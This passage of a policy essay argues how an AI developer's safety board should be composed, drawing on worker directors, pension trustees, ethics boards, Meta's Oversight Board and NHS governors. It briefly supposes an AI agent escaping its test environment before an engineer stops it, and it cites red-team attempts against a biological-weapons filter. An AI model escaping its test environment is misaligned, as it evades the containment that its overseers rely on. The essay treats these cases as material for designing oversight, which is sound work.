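The later studies also look at weaker rights. The German reform determined whether employees got a third of the seats or none, and Finnish employees are entitled to only a fifth unless they agree otherwise with the company. Shareholders keep a secure majority in both cases. Blandhol and colleagues suggest that minority seats may have little influence on strategy or pay. These findings don't rule out a larger effect where employees get half the seats, as in the companies Gorton and Schmid studied.

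In Finland, most worker representatives sat on the management team, where fewer than 2% had a vote, according to a 1992 survey. When Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 representatives in 2020, fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One said that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". Worker representatives on a safety board could easily end up in the same position if the board sees a model only after the launch date is fixed.

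Employees in these countries also had other ways to influence their employers. In Germany, employees at individual workplaces elect works councils, which have a say over working hours, workplace safety and staffing, and board representatives typically sit on these councils too. Unions negotiate minimum pay for whole industries. A board seat adds less where workers already have these rights than it might at an American technology company without a union.

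### Evidence on health and safety

Of these five studies, only the Finnish one measured anything close to safety. Harju and colleagues counted workers who took more than ten working days of sick leave because of a long illness or an accident. About 8% of workers over 40 did so in a year, and worker representation lowered this share by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3. They conclude that they can rule out even small improvements. That seems slightly too strong, since the usual margin of error allows a fall of up to about 0.8 points, or a tenth of all such absences.

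The result is still discouraging, but board representatives may have had little left to fix, because every Finnish workplace with at least ten employees must already elect a health and safety representative. In a 2009 survey, every workplace with more than 150 employees had one. Long sick leave is also a poor measure of rare disasters, because most of it is unrelated to accidents.

Research on unions is a little more encouraging. Alison Morantz, a law professor, found in 2013 that unionised coal mines in the United States had fewer serious injuries and deaths than non-union ones. But miners can die when a tunnel collapses, so they have a strong reason to speak up. An engineer at an AI developer is in no more danger from its models than anybody else and earns far more from them, so her claim to a seat has to rest on what she knows.

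### What an AI developer's employees know and what they own

Employees run the evaluations, so they learn about a failed test before any director does. They also learn about near misses first. Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment and an engineer stops it within a minute. Nobody outside the company notices, and at the next board meeting the directors may see only one line about "monitoring improvements". An employee on the board could ask what the agent was doing when the engineer found it.

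In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also took a public position on how fast the industry should move, by signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories were far more than a few malcontents, but their number doesn't show what most employees of any one developer think. People who disagreed didn't sign, and presumably neither did people who agreed but worried about their jobs. A secret ballot for a board seat would be a better test of opinion.

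The result of such a ballot might disappoint people who want a cautious board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back and the directors resigned. At the time, OpenAI was preparing a share sale that would let employees turn some of their holdings into cash. Many of them surely trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and the money may have mattered less than it seems from outside. Whatever their reasons, an employee on that board who had voted against Altman would have been opposed by nearly all her colleagues.

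Employees' shares create a conflict of interest even without a crisis. Suppose an employee with $2 million in company shares has to vote on a three-month delay. If she expects it to cut the share price by 5%, voting for it costs her $100,000. She may do it anyway, but a safety board should not depend on that. Her colleagues, who would vote on her re-election, own shares too.

### An elected seat or a protected way to report

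A developer could get much of the same information by letting any employee report to the board in confidence. Reports could come from every team, whereas an elected member in a company of 3,000 people has probably worked on only one or two and hears about trouble elsewhere only if a colleague tells her. Employees also wouldn't have to win an election or sell their shares to report a problem.

Whether employees use such a channel depends on how safe they feel. Suppose ten people know that a summary for the board leaves out a failed test, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The board then has a 65% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 2%, the board's chance falls to 18%.

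That fear is plausible. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent some of its directors a memo criticising the company's security. He later claimed that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, but OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised with the board led to it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who heard the story may be more reluctant to write to directors.

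California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report them. Directors must receive these reports at least once a quarter, which is too slow if a release is days away. A safety board should receive urgent reports within a day, and they should go directly to one of its independent members, because the board would again be relying on management if the company's lawyers summarized them first.

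Unlike a worker who submits a written report, an elected member hears management's answer, may notice that it avoids the question, and can ask again. She can also put the matter on the agenda and vote. A board that receives an anonymous message about "problems with the cyber tests" may not know which tests to ask for and may have no way of asking the sender.

A developer should set up the reporting channel first, because it is cheap and an elected member would need it anyway. The seat is worth adding if the board approves releases. If the board only gets a quarterly presentation, an elected member would probably be like the Finnish representatives, well informed about decisions that others had already made.

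### Designing the seat

The biggest difficulty is that an employee is not independent. Her salary alone is a material tie to the company, so she would be an odd choice for the independent committee that the White House Accord requires. The German union seats offer a possible solution, since employees elect members who need not work for the company. An AI developer's staff could elect a former employee, a university researcher or somebody from a professional body. This member would know less about daily work than a current employee, but she could receive the confidential reports, talk to staff without a manager present and vote without risking her job.

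All employees below executive rank should have one vote each, in a secret ballot run by an outside firm. Votes should not depend on shares, even at a company like Anthropic that has a separate share class for employees, because the people with the most votes would be those with the most to gain from a release. Candidates should be required to have worked on testing, security or incident response, but voting should not be limited to the safety and security teams, even though they know most about the risks. If it were, the chief executive could change the electorate by moving people between teams, and voters in a small group are easier to pressure.

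One worker seat is enough on a board of seven. The Finnish default of 20% would also round to one seat, and would give two on a board of ten. More worker seats would add little information, because the reports come from the whole staff, and would leave fewer seats for experts and outsiders. Employees should elect a substitute along with the member, as worker-participation.eu's text of the 1976 act allows, so that the seat does not stay empty if the member leaves.

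Like the expert members, the employees' member should not hold shares or options. An employee who holds some when elected can sell them before taking the seat, and if the shares don't trade publicly, the company can buy them at the price of its last share sale. An employee who would rather keep her shares can still attend meetings and speak, but should not vote on releases.

If the developer does choose a current employee, it has to protect her job. German law forbids companies to disadvantage employee representatives, including in promotion, because of their work on the board. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's text of the one-third law also forbids favouring them, which makes sense because a company can win over a critic by giving her a better job. But the 1976 act has a gap that a developer should not copy. A member who holds her seat as an employee loses it when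 she stops working for the company, so dismissing her also removes her from the board.

To close this gap, the developer's charter could let her finish her term whatever happens to her job. It could also forbid the company to dismiss her during the term or for a year afterwards, unless the board's independent members agree that it has a good reason. Only the employees should be able to remove her early. In Germany this takes three quarters of the votes cast, which is high enough for her to keep her seat after an unpopular vote to delay a launch.

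## Whether to give users and the public seats

A board of seven with three experts and one member elected by employees has three seats left. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants members of the public on the boards of AI companies. It also warns that other directors may find such members a nuisance before seeing any benefit. Whether a public seat is worth that trouble depends on its purpose, and people who argue for public members often give several reasons at once.

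### Consent, knowledge and trust

One reason to give users and the public seats is consent. People who bear a risk should have a say in it, even if they never improve a decision. Evidence can only show whether a seat gives them that say, which depends on whether they chose the member, whether they can remove her, and whether she could stop a release they would refuse. If the chief executive picked her from a list of friendly professors, the answer to all three is probably no.

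Another reason to give users and the public seats is that they may know about harms that experts miss. A hospital receptionist, for example, knows what happens on the ward when the computers go down. The best test would be to give the same safety file to several panels, some with lay members and some without, and count the harms each panel finds. Minutes showing that a lay member raised a new problem and the board changed its decision would be weaker but still useful evidence.

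People also argue that outsiders trust a board more if it includes people like them. A survey could test this by describing the same decision to all respondents and varying only who made it. Even if the survey found this effect, the added trust could be misplaced. If people trust a board because a nurse sits on it, but she never sees the test results, they become less wary even though her seat hasn't made them safer.

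These arguments apply differently to users and to the public. Users chose the product, and many want the next version soon. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers. A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering. A member elected by users might well have voted to keep a model that some of them liked for the wrong reasons. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have opened a chatbot. The consent argument is much stronger for her than for a customer, who can cancel.

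### Pension fund trustees

American public pension funds provide some of the best evidence on how representative board members perform, because their trustees come from different groups and every investment has a return. In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018) studied 13,559 private equity investments made by 212 pension funds between 1990 and 2011. Private equity here means funds that buy companies, back start-ups or invest in property.

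Some trustees are government officials, some are members of the pension plan, such as teachers and police officers, and some come from the general public. The table shows how the annual return after fees changed when a group's share of the board was ten percentage points higher, compared with giving those seats to appointed plan members:

| Trustees with a larger share of the board | Difference in annual return |
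| --- | --- |
| Officials whom another official appointed | 0.9 points lower |
| Officials who sit on the board because of their job, such as a state treasurer | 0.5 points lower |
| Plan members whom other members elected | 0.2 to 0.4 points lower |
| Appointed members of the public | No better, and no clear sign that they did worse |

In a 2016 draft, Andonov and colleagues report that the average board had about nine members and the average investment returned about 10% a year. Ten percentage points of a board's membership is therefore about one seat, and boards that filled that seat by election instead of appointment tended to have slightly but noticeably lower returns.

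The elected members' shortfall almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for boards' financial experience. For the draft, they collected the biographies of trustees at 41 of the largest funds and found that boards with more of this experience earned more. Their estimates imply that a board of five with two former asset managers would earn about 1.65 points a year more than a similar board with one. Andonov and colleagues give an example in slides from 2019. In May 2014, a school band director proposed that the Illinois teachers' pension fund commit up to $20 million to a venture capital fund, and the board agreed. The investment may have been a good one, but his training gave him little help in judging it.

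The officials did worse even though they had fairly extensive relevant experience. They favoured investments in their own state, and those investments tended to do badly. Returns were also lower when trustees had received more campaign money from the finance industry. At a fund with $10 billion, an extra $100,000 in contributions was associated with a return 0.24 percentage points lower. Paul Silvester, a former Connecticut treasurer, had an MBA and had worked as an investment banker, but he took bribes to steer pension money. His state put $27.5 million into one fund that lost 34.4% a year.

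These results suggest that a public member's other interests are a bigger concern for a safety board than her lack of training. On a board with three experts, colleagues who understand evaluations can make up for her lack of training. They can't easily make up for a member who wants a job, a donation or a data centre in her home town.

The study has no natural experiment like the German reform on worker directors, so states that put many officials on their boards may differ from others in ways that explain the pattern. However, laws and charters usually fixed the mix of trustees long before private equity mattered to these funds, and the pattern also held among funds whose mix had not changed since at least 1985. Foundations, endowments and company pension funds in states with many political trustees did no worse than those elsewhere, which is evidence against the explanation that those states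 generally lack good investors.

All trustees should want good returns, so a study of returns can't show whether lay members make better choices about how much risk to accept. The elected trustees also may not have represented the people who bore the risk. Many states protect promised pensions by law, so taxpayers may have to cover losses while retired teachers still receive their full pensions.

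A "public" seat can also go to someone who works in a related industry. In the 2016 draft, more than 42% of the appointed public trustees had experience in asset management. The three public representatives on the board of California's teachers' fund in 2014 worked for an investment bank, a venture capital firm and an insurer. An AI developer could similarly give a "public" seat to a technology investor.

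### Lay members of research ethics boards

Research ethics boards decide whether scientists may run a study on people. American federal rules require each board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The same person can meet both requirements, so a university could fill its board with four of its own scientists and one retired schoolteacher.

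A teacher on a research ethics board will lose any vote in which she is alone. But the board can't approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present, so if she is the only non-scientist there and she leaves, the voting has to stop. An AI developer's safety board could copy this rule for votes on releases, though not for emergency halts.

The retired teacher's lack of training is useful when the board reviews the form that patients sign. If she can't tell from it that a drug may damage the liver, many patients won't be able to either, and a liver specialist is a poor judge of whether they can. On a safety board, a public member could check the summary that a developer publishes with a new model in the same way. Checking that a summary is clear is different from finding a danger the specialists missed, which is the benefit claimed in the knowledge argument. One retired teacher's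 experience is limited, and the danger may lie in a kind of work she has never done.

Federal rules are stricter for research in prisons. At least one member of the board must be a prisoner or someone with the background to represent prisoners, and most members must have no other connection with the prison. These rules are more useful to a developer than a general call for diversity, because they are based on who might get hurt and who could pressure those people.

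Even so, the prisoners' representative can't consent for anybody else. Each prisoner still decides whether to take part, and can withdraw. People harmed by an attack that a model made easier never get that choice, and a seat on a safety board doesn't give it to them. The seat is still worth having, but at best it gives them someone who sees the evidence beforehand and has no reason to want the release approved.

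### Google's advisory council

In March 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of eight outsiders who would meet four times a year to discuss the ethics of its work on AI. Google closed the council nine days later, before its first meeting.

The members included the computer scientists Joanna Bryson and De Kai, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti. Critics objected mainly to the other two members, Kay Coles James and Dyan Gibbens. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics pointed to her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Gibbens ran a drone company, and many Google employees had protested the year before against Google's work on military drones. More than 2,000 employees signed a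 petition to remove James, and Acquisti resigned.

Google presumably wanted a range of political opinion, and James could have spoken for millions of Americans whose views are rare in Silicon Valley. If people trust a body that includes people like them, her appointment might have raised trust among conservatives. It clearly lowered trust among many of Google's own staff, who thought her views disqualified her from judging technology that would affect the people she had spoken against. A body can't represent every group, and some groups will distrust it because of who else is on it. The protest came largely from employees and academics, so it doesn't show what the wider public thought.

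Google had chosen all eight members itself, so critics could treat each appointment as the company's judgment about whose opinions deserved a hearing. That made it harder for the council to survive the dispute. If several outside organisations had nominated the members, employees might still have objected to James, but Google could have replied that it had no right to remove her. Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving the first appointments to a special formation committee with enough time and expertise. Such a committee would probably have caught the problem earlier, but one made up of Google executives would have had the same difficulty defending its choice.

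### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Culliford (2020), in *Factbox*, reports that the board began with 20 members, including four co-chairs who had helped to select the rest. The company planned to expand the board to about 40, but it had only 23 members after new ones joined in 2022.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust and appointed the trustees, who formally appoint the board's members. A committee of existing members reviews candidates. Anyone may suggest a candidate, but users can't vote members on or off. Harris (2022), writing for Meta in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board*, said the company and the board had together selected the three members who joined that year. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years (Carozza and San Martín, *Oversight Board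 Leadership Update*).

The Oversight Board's members come from many countries and speak more than 30 languages, and its *Get to Know Our Board Members* claims that they reflect the diverse users of Meta's services. But at least ten trained as lawyers and at least four have worked as journalists. They include a Nobel Peace Prize winner, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights and a former editor of *The Guardian*. These are good qualifications for interpreting rules about speech, but few Facebook users have similar backgrounds.

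Panels of five members prepare the decisions, and a majority of the whole board must approve them. Each panel includes someone from the region the case concerns, so the board gets local knowledge without twenty people having to study every post. That knowledge is limited, however, because one member may have to cover a region with dozens of languages.

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual cases unless doing so would break the law, according to the board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The board's recommendations about Meta's rules are not binding, but the company has to respond to them within 60 days. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the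 company implemented about 75% of them. The board's home page gives 60% for recommendations implemented or in progress, though that may be an older count.

Such percentages reveal little about what changed, because a clearer notification counts the same as a new rule on violent threats. Meta's list for the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations. Meta marks 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and plans no further updates on the other two.

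Two decisions from September 2026 are better evidence that outsiders can catch harms a company misses. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) describes a fake video of a Scottish politician making a statement about refugees. Meta left it up, partly because none of its trusted partners had flagged it. The board found that the video broke Meta's rules on hate speech, and Meta said it would take it down. In the other case, someone ridiculed a Muslim activist by altering her television interview about menstrual health. Meta had automatically closed both a complaint about the video and the appeal that followed.

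These harms seem to have come to light because somebody complained, not because a board member had experienced them. The board has also received more than 10,000 public comments. A safety board can therefore learn much of what the public knows without having a public member, just as employees can report a problem without having a seat. A developer should let outsiders submit evidence of harm, and someone other than management should decide which reports the board sees.

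The Meta Oversight Board's first review of an account ban shows the limits of its power. In June 2026 it upheld Meta's ban of an account with more than 70,000 followers for threatening a journalist. According to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*, it also found that Meta explained such bans badly, and recommended a page where users could see their violations and appeals. The decision on the ban was binding, but Meta promised only to consider the recommendation, which could help millions of users.

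When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, its Oversight Board could criticise the changes only afterwards. An AI developer that copied this division of power would let outsiders overrule individual chatbot answers but only advise on whether to release the next model.

The board's money still comes from the company it judges. In May 2026 Meta extended its funding through 2028, but Quartz (2026) reports, citing Engadget, that part of the money for 2028 had not yet arrived because talks about the board's future were unfinished. The board also wants to work with AI companies, but that would require changes to its legal documents, and Meta has not moved forward with them. Despite this dependence, the board's co-chairs issued a public statement in October 2026 about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections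 in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

### Users in many countries and people not yet born

More than three billion people use Meta's services, so a board of twenty would have one member for about every 150 million users. A safety board with two public members can't represent the world country by country. A Brazilian member may know more about Brazil than her colleagues do, but she can't tell them what Brazilians think about the risk of an engineered pandemic, and she may know no more about that than a Canadian member would.

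It makes more sense to choose public members by the harms they would have to deal with. If the main danger is attacks on hospital computers, a nurse from São Paulo and a hospital manager from Leeds share relevant experience, and either could explain what a two-day shutdown does to patients. A developer could pick the two or three most serious harms in its own risk assessment, then look for public members among the people who would deal with the results. This would leave out people affected by harms the assessment missed, so the board should review the list of harms each year, using outside reports.

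People who haven't been born can't vote, complain or dismiss a member who speaks for them badly. Two members could both claim to represent them, one favoring faster research because it might cure diseases they would otherwise have, the other opposing it because a catastrophe might prevent them from ever existing. Ministers in Wales appoint a commissioner for future generations, who can make recommendations to public bodies but can't block their decisions. A similar advisory role seems about right for a safety board. The board could ask one member to write down, before each major release, which harms the company could not undo later. A vote on behalf of future people would give that member's own opinions undue authority, because those people can never object.

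### Four ways to choose public members

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Can select for skills and check for conflicts of interest | The company may choose people who won't trouble it |
| Election | Voters can choose and replace the member | Few people vote, and organised groups can win |
| Nomination by organisations | Outsiders control the list of candidates | Somebody has to choose the organisations |
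| Selection by lot | Neither the company nor a lobby picks the person | A few random people may share the same blind spot |

In the pension study, appointed plan members had more relevant experience than elected ones. But a governor making appointments did not necessarily have a free choice. At the Texas teachers' fund, the governor fills two seats from three candidates whom employees of public school districts have nominated. This is closer to nomination than to a chief executive inviting people she knows.

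Facebook's experience with elections is discouraging. From 2009, it let users vote on changes to some of its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and 88% of those voters opposed a package of changes that would end the voting system. Facebook ended the system anyway because turnout was far below the threshold. A developer would get more votes if it advertised the election better, but the election would still exclude people at risk who aren't its customers.

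Selection by lot is better suited to a citizens' assembly, which brings together dozens of randomly selected people, than to one or two seats on a board. If 30% of the public would refuse a certain risk, there is a 49% chance that neither of two people drawn at random would refuse it. With ten people, the chance that none would refuse falls to about 3%. Many of those drawn will also decline to serve, and the ones who accept may be unusually interested in AI or have unusually flexible jobs.

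For a small safety board, nomination by organisations seems the best of the four, though no study has compared them on such a board. The US Food and Drug Administration has used a version of this method to choose consumer representatives for its advisory committees, with consumer organisations nominating candidates and voting on them. An AI developer could ask groups such as patient organisations, nurses' associations and consumer groups for three names per seat, and the board's independent members would then choose among them. Any group that takes money from an AI developer should declare it and stay out of the nomination. The developer should publish the full list of groups it asked, so that outsiders can see who is missing.

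Two public members are enough on a board of seven, which leaves one seat for somebody who knows how boards work. Having a second public member makes it harder for the rest of the board to dismiss an objection as one person's worry, and the two can come from groups that face different harms. The company should call them public members, not representatives of the public, because nobody will have elected them.

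Pay affects who can accept a seat. Axon paid the members of its earlier ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, according to Schuett and colleagues. That may be generous for two meetings a year, but a nurse who has to read a 200-page report before every release will need time off work. If the developer doesn't cover lost wages, its candidates will probably be limited to retired executives and professors.

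## Dividing work between a small committee and a representative body

Two public members on a board of seven can't show how much risk the public would accept. A developer can ease this problem by setting up two bodies. A small committee makes the technical and urgent decisions, while a larger council sets the level of risk the committee must work to, appoints some of its members or requires it to explain its actions. English hospitals have had a similar arrangement for more than twenty years.

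### Elected governors in English hospitals

Foundation trusts, first set up in 2004, are hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) that have more freedom from central control than other trusts. Each has a council of governors as well as a board of directors. Local people, patients and staff can join as members and elect most of the governors, while universities, local authorities and other partners appoint the rest. *Meta-regulation meets deliberation* (Millar, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average trust had about 13,500 members and a council of about 30. Public governors held 53% of the seats, appointed governors 23%, staff 19%, and patients and carers 5%. Most councils met four times a year.

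The governors appoint the chair and the other non-executive directors, set their pay and can remove them. NHS Providers' *Navigating uncertainty around Councils of Governors* (2026) lists further powers, including choosing the auditor and approving mergers and the choice of chief executive. But governors, like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, influence most decisions only through the directors they appoint.

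### How much influence the governors had

The evaluations are mostly disappointing. *Investigating the governance of NHS Foundation Trusts* (Allen, Wright and colleagues, 2011) followed four trusts from 2007 to 2009. Members and governors gave the hospitals useful knowledge about what local people wanted, but this came at significant cost, and not all governors felt able to hold the trust to account. *The new governance arrangements for NHS foundation trust hospitals* concludes that foundation trusts failed to deliver local accountability. It also covers four hospitals, possibly the same ones, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence.

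Later research was also critical. *Meta-regulation meets Deliberation* concludes that governors took part in what looked like deliberation, but that it gave executives more opportunities to legitimise their decisions. Because performance figures determined priorities, what governors learned from patients could be overlooked.

This was partly because governors often lacked the time and technical skill to interpret those figures, according to earlier studies that Millar and colleagues cite. The trust's chair also chairs the council, so someone whose work the governors are supposed to judge runs their meetings. NHS Providers' *Beyond Councils of Governors* (2026) describes an event that year for trust chairs and staff, where some attendees said that governors' reports on their hospital visits had disappeared into a "black hole". They agreed that a council could be merely symbolic if its board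 didn't want to listen.

Governors did achieve some things. Attendees at the same event said staff governors had given early warnings of pressure on hospitals during the COVID pandemic, and that councils could be very effective on executive pay. In LabourList's *Labour must not weaken democratic accountability in the NHS* (2026), a London governor describes a colleague who spent nine months photographing parking problems until the hospital solved them. A lay council can't find flaws in a model's safeguards this way, because they aren't visible to everyone as parking problems are.

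None of these studies shows whether governors made patients safer. Foundation trusts generally performed better than other hospitals, but Allen and colleagues say this is because only better performers could become foundation trusts.

### The government's decision to drop the requirement

In 2026 the British government introduced a bill that would end the requirement to have governors. The governors' powers would either disappear or pass to the Secretary of State, the health minister, according to the government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026). Hospitals would have to find their own ways of listening to patients and staff. One opposition MP calculated that the minister would be responsible for appointing 143 chairs and roughly 1,000 other non-executive directors (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026)). By 15 November the bill had moved from the Commons to the House of Lords, according to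 Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), so it was not yet law. The government wants it in force by April 2027.

The government argues that governors duplicate national oversight and that one model doesn't suit every community. Its equality assessment, also called *Health Bill* (2026), describes governors' impact as variable and suggests that they tend to be older and perhaps better off than the people they serve, though nobody publishes national figures. Some people consulted complained that councils got in the way when boards had to make difficult but necessary decisions. For a safety board, this complaint could count in the council's favour, because executives would probably make it about any body that delayed a release.

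A Labour MP asked for examples of governors influencing a trust. A Conservative who wanted to keep governors replied that he had some sympathy with the criticism, but that the government should give them more power instead of abolishing them. The people at the NHS Providers event would also have preferred reform to abolition.

The power to dismiss directors is too drastic for everyday use, which may be why it gave governors so little influence. A developer's council also needs a power it can use regularly, such as approving or rejecting any increase in the company's risk limit.

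### Citizens' assemblies and AI developers' experiments

Governments have also asked people chosen by lot to deliberate on difficult questions. AI developers have tried shorter exercises, mostly online, about how their models should behave.

| Exercise | Who took part | What happened to the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland's assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 citizens, picked at random to match the population | It recommended ending the constitutional ban, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum |
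| France's climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 people, picked by lot to match the population | President Macron rejected three of its 149 proposals at once, and his government later weakened or dropped many others |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, and later added one about disability to the rules for its Claude models |
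| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta published the results, but it is hard to trace them to particular changes |
| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec (its rules for how models behave), 2025 | About 1,000 people from several countries | OpenAI adopted some of the suggested changes and put off or declined others |

The Irish and French assemblies worked in similar ways, but their recommendations fared very differently. Ireland could change its constitution only by referendum, so voters made the final decision. In France, members depended on Macron's promise to pass on their proposals "without filter", and they later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had handled the proposals. The developers' exercises were closer to the French one, since each company decided what to adopt. Their participants also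 considered how a chatbot should behave, a much easier question than how much risk of catastrophe a company may take.

The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019. A council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, picks topics for separate assemblies, and the regional parliament has to give reasons if it rejects their recommendations. This system suits a developer better than a single assembly would, because a company will want to revise its limits as its models improve.

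### A committee of seven and a council of 25

Suppose a developer sets up a seven-member safety committee. Three members are experts in AI and computer security, two come from other hazardous industries, such as aviation and chemicals, and one is an auditor. A council of 25 people, chosen by lot, names the seventh. The council consists of five employees, eight users and twelve people from groups that the company's own risk assessment lists as likely victims, such as hospital staff and patients.

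The committee can refuse a release or halt a training run. The council sets the limits on risk, can replace the member it named and can demand written reasons for any decision within two weeks. It can lower a limit with 13 votes but needs 17 to raise one. Employees and users together have 13 votes, so they can't raise a limit without votes from at least four of the people who would bear the risk.

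All seven committee members would have to be directors for the committee to use the board's authority. The company could still meet the White House Accord's requirement for an independent committee, because its employees would sit only on the council.

Two boards that decide everything by simple majority serve as comparisons. One has five experts in AI and security. The other has fifteen seats, three for such experts and twelve for workers, users and the public. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has tested these designs against each other.

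**Releasing a model.** The company reports that testers tried 2,000 times to get past the filter on biological weapons and failed every time. The council's limit is one success per 1,000 attempts. As before, this result is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5 per 1,000, so the committee refuses the release and asks for more tests. Another 1,000 failed attempts would lower that upper bound to about one per 1,000. The five experts would do the same arithmetic, but without a limit they might decide that 1.5 is good enough, based on their own opinion of how much risk strangers should bear. On the board of fifteen, some members might vote on the failure rate and others on whether they want the model, and each would have less time to speak.

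To compare accuracy on questions of fact, suppose that AI and security experts are right 75% of the time, the auditor and the two members from other industries 70%, and everybody else 60%. The table shows how often the majority is right:

| How members judge | Five experts | Committee of seven | Board of fifteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone judges independently | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Half the time, the AI and security experts all follow a company summary that is right 40% of the time | 65% | 70% | 75% |
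| Half the time, every member follows that summary | 65% | 64% | 63% |

As in the earlier examples, the five experts lose their lead when a bad summary misleads only them. The committee of seven is never the best of the three on this measure, but it is never far behind. It does worst when a model creates a danger for which the council hasn't set a limit. The committee then has to wait for the council or guess what it would accept, while the board of fifteen already includes workers and members of the public.

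**Halting a run within hours.** If each member again has a 30% chance of answering the phone within an hour, a majority of the five experts has about a 16% chance of voting in time, compared with 13% for the board of seven and 5% for the board of fifteen. All three boards therefore need an expert on call who can order a halt alone. This is easiest for the board of five, whose members are each on call one week in five. The other two boards have only three AI and security experts each, so those experts are on call every third week. The committee could train its members from other industries to join the rota, since someone who has shut down a chemical plant has experience of stopping an expensive operation before knowing all the facts.

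The decision to restart can wait two days. If each member has an 80% chance of being free in that time, each of the three boards has a more than 90% chance of assembling a majority, and the board of fifteen has the highest chance. The council of 25 has no part in either decision, but can ask for the reasons afterwards.

**Raising the accepted level of risk.** A rival releases a stronger model, and the company asks to double the limit to two successes per 1,000 attempts. At 100,000 attempts a month, that allows 200 successes instead of 100. The five experts could explain these numbers best and agree to the change in an afternoon, but they are worst suited to this decision because the people at risk would have no say in it.

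Under the other design, the committee explains to the council what the change would mean, the council questions the company and an outside critic, and 17 of its 25 members have to agree. If the council is treated as a simple random sample of the people it is drawn from, the increase has about a 0.4% chance of passing when 40% of those people would accept it, and a 27% chance when 60% would. With a board of fifteen that required ten votes, the chances would be 3% and 40%. The council is better at stopping an unpopular increase and worse at passing a popular one. That seems the right priority, because the company can ask again next year but can't undo an attack.

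The council is also slow. It might need six weeks to hear the evidence, and a company that is losing customers will press the committee to find a way around the council. For example, the committee could keep to the council's limit on the success rate but release the model to ten times as many people. If attempts also rise tenfold, so will successes, even though the rate hasn't changed. The council should therefore also limit the expected number of successes per month.

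To get five candidates for each of the 25 seats, a developer would need to send about 2,000 invitations. This assumes the same response rate as Britain's climate assembly in 2020, whose organisers sent 30,000 letters to fill 110 places and received replies from about 6% of households. The developer should pay the members and replace some of them each year, so that they don't all leave at once or grow too comfortable with the company.

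### Objections to having two bodies

*A council without power would have little influence.* The NHS experience largely supports this objection, since governors had considerable legal powers and still struggled to influence their hospitals. People at the NHS Providers event warned that patient panels without such powers may "lack teeth". The remedy is to require the council's approval for some decisions, above all raising a limit. The company should write this requirement into its charter, which directors can't change without a stockholder vote. A board resolution is weaker, because the board could reverse it in the week before a launch.

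*Having two bodies makes it less clear who is responsible.* After an accident, the committee could blame the council's limit, while the council could blame the committee's estimate. *Hospital governance accountability structure* summarises a 2010 study of six English trusts in which directors felt strongly accountable to their regulator, especially for money, but there was some confusion about who answered for the quality of care. A developer can reduce this confusion by publishing a list that assigns each decision to one body. The council answers for the limit, and the committee signs a statement that the model is within it. If either fails to act, the old limit remains in force and the developer may not release the model.

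The council knows only what the committee tells it. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th December 2011* (2011) records a House of Lords proposal to address this problem by letting governors attend all meetings of their trust's board. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 then gave governors the board's agendas and minutes, and let them call directors in for questioning. The critical findings of 2019 suggest that this was not enough. A lay member who receives 200 pages of test results may still need the committee to explain them.

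The council therefore needs advice that the committee doesn't control. It should elect its own chair and have a small budget for a secretary and a technical adviser. Before any vote to raise a limit, it should hear from the outside auditor without management present. The committee member the council named can also warn it about problems, but as a director she has to keep the company's secrets. The company should agree in advance what she may pass on, and let her tell the council whenever the committee outvotes her on a safety question.

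## Rules that let members use what they know

A board with the right members can still decide badly if only one member knows a crucial fact and doesn't share it. Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the group's combined information favours one option but each member's own information favours another. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with three people, seven arguments for one option and four for the other.

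Suppose the three people are a safety board deciding whether to release a model, and every argument carries equal weight. Management's summary gives them all the same four reasons to release and one reason to delay. Each member also knows two reasons to delay that nobody else has:

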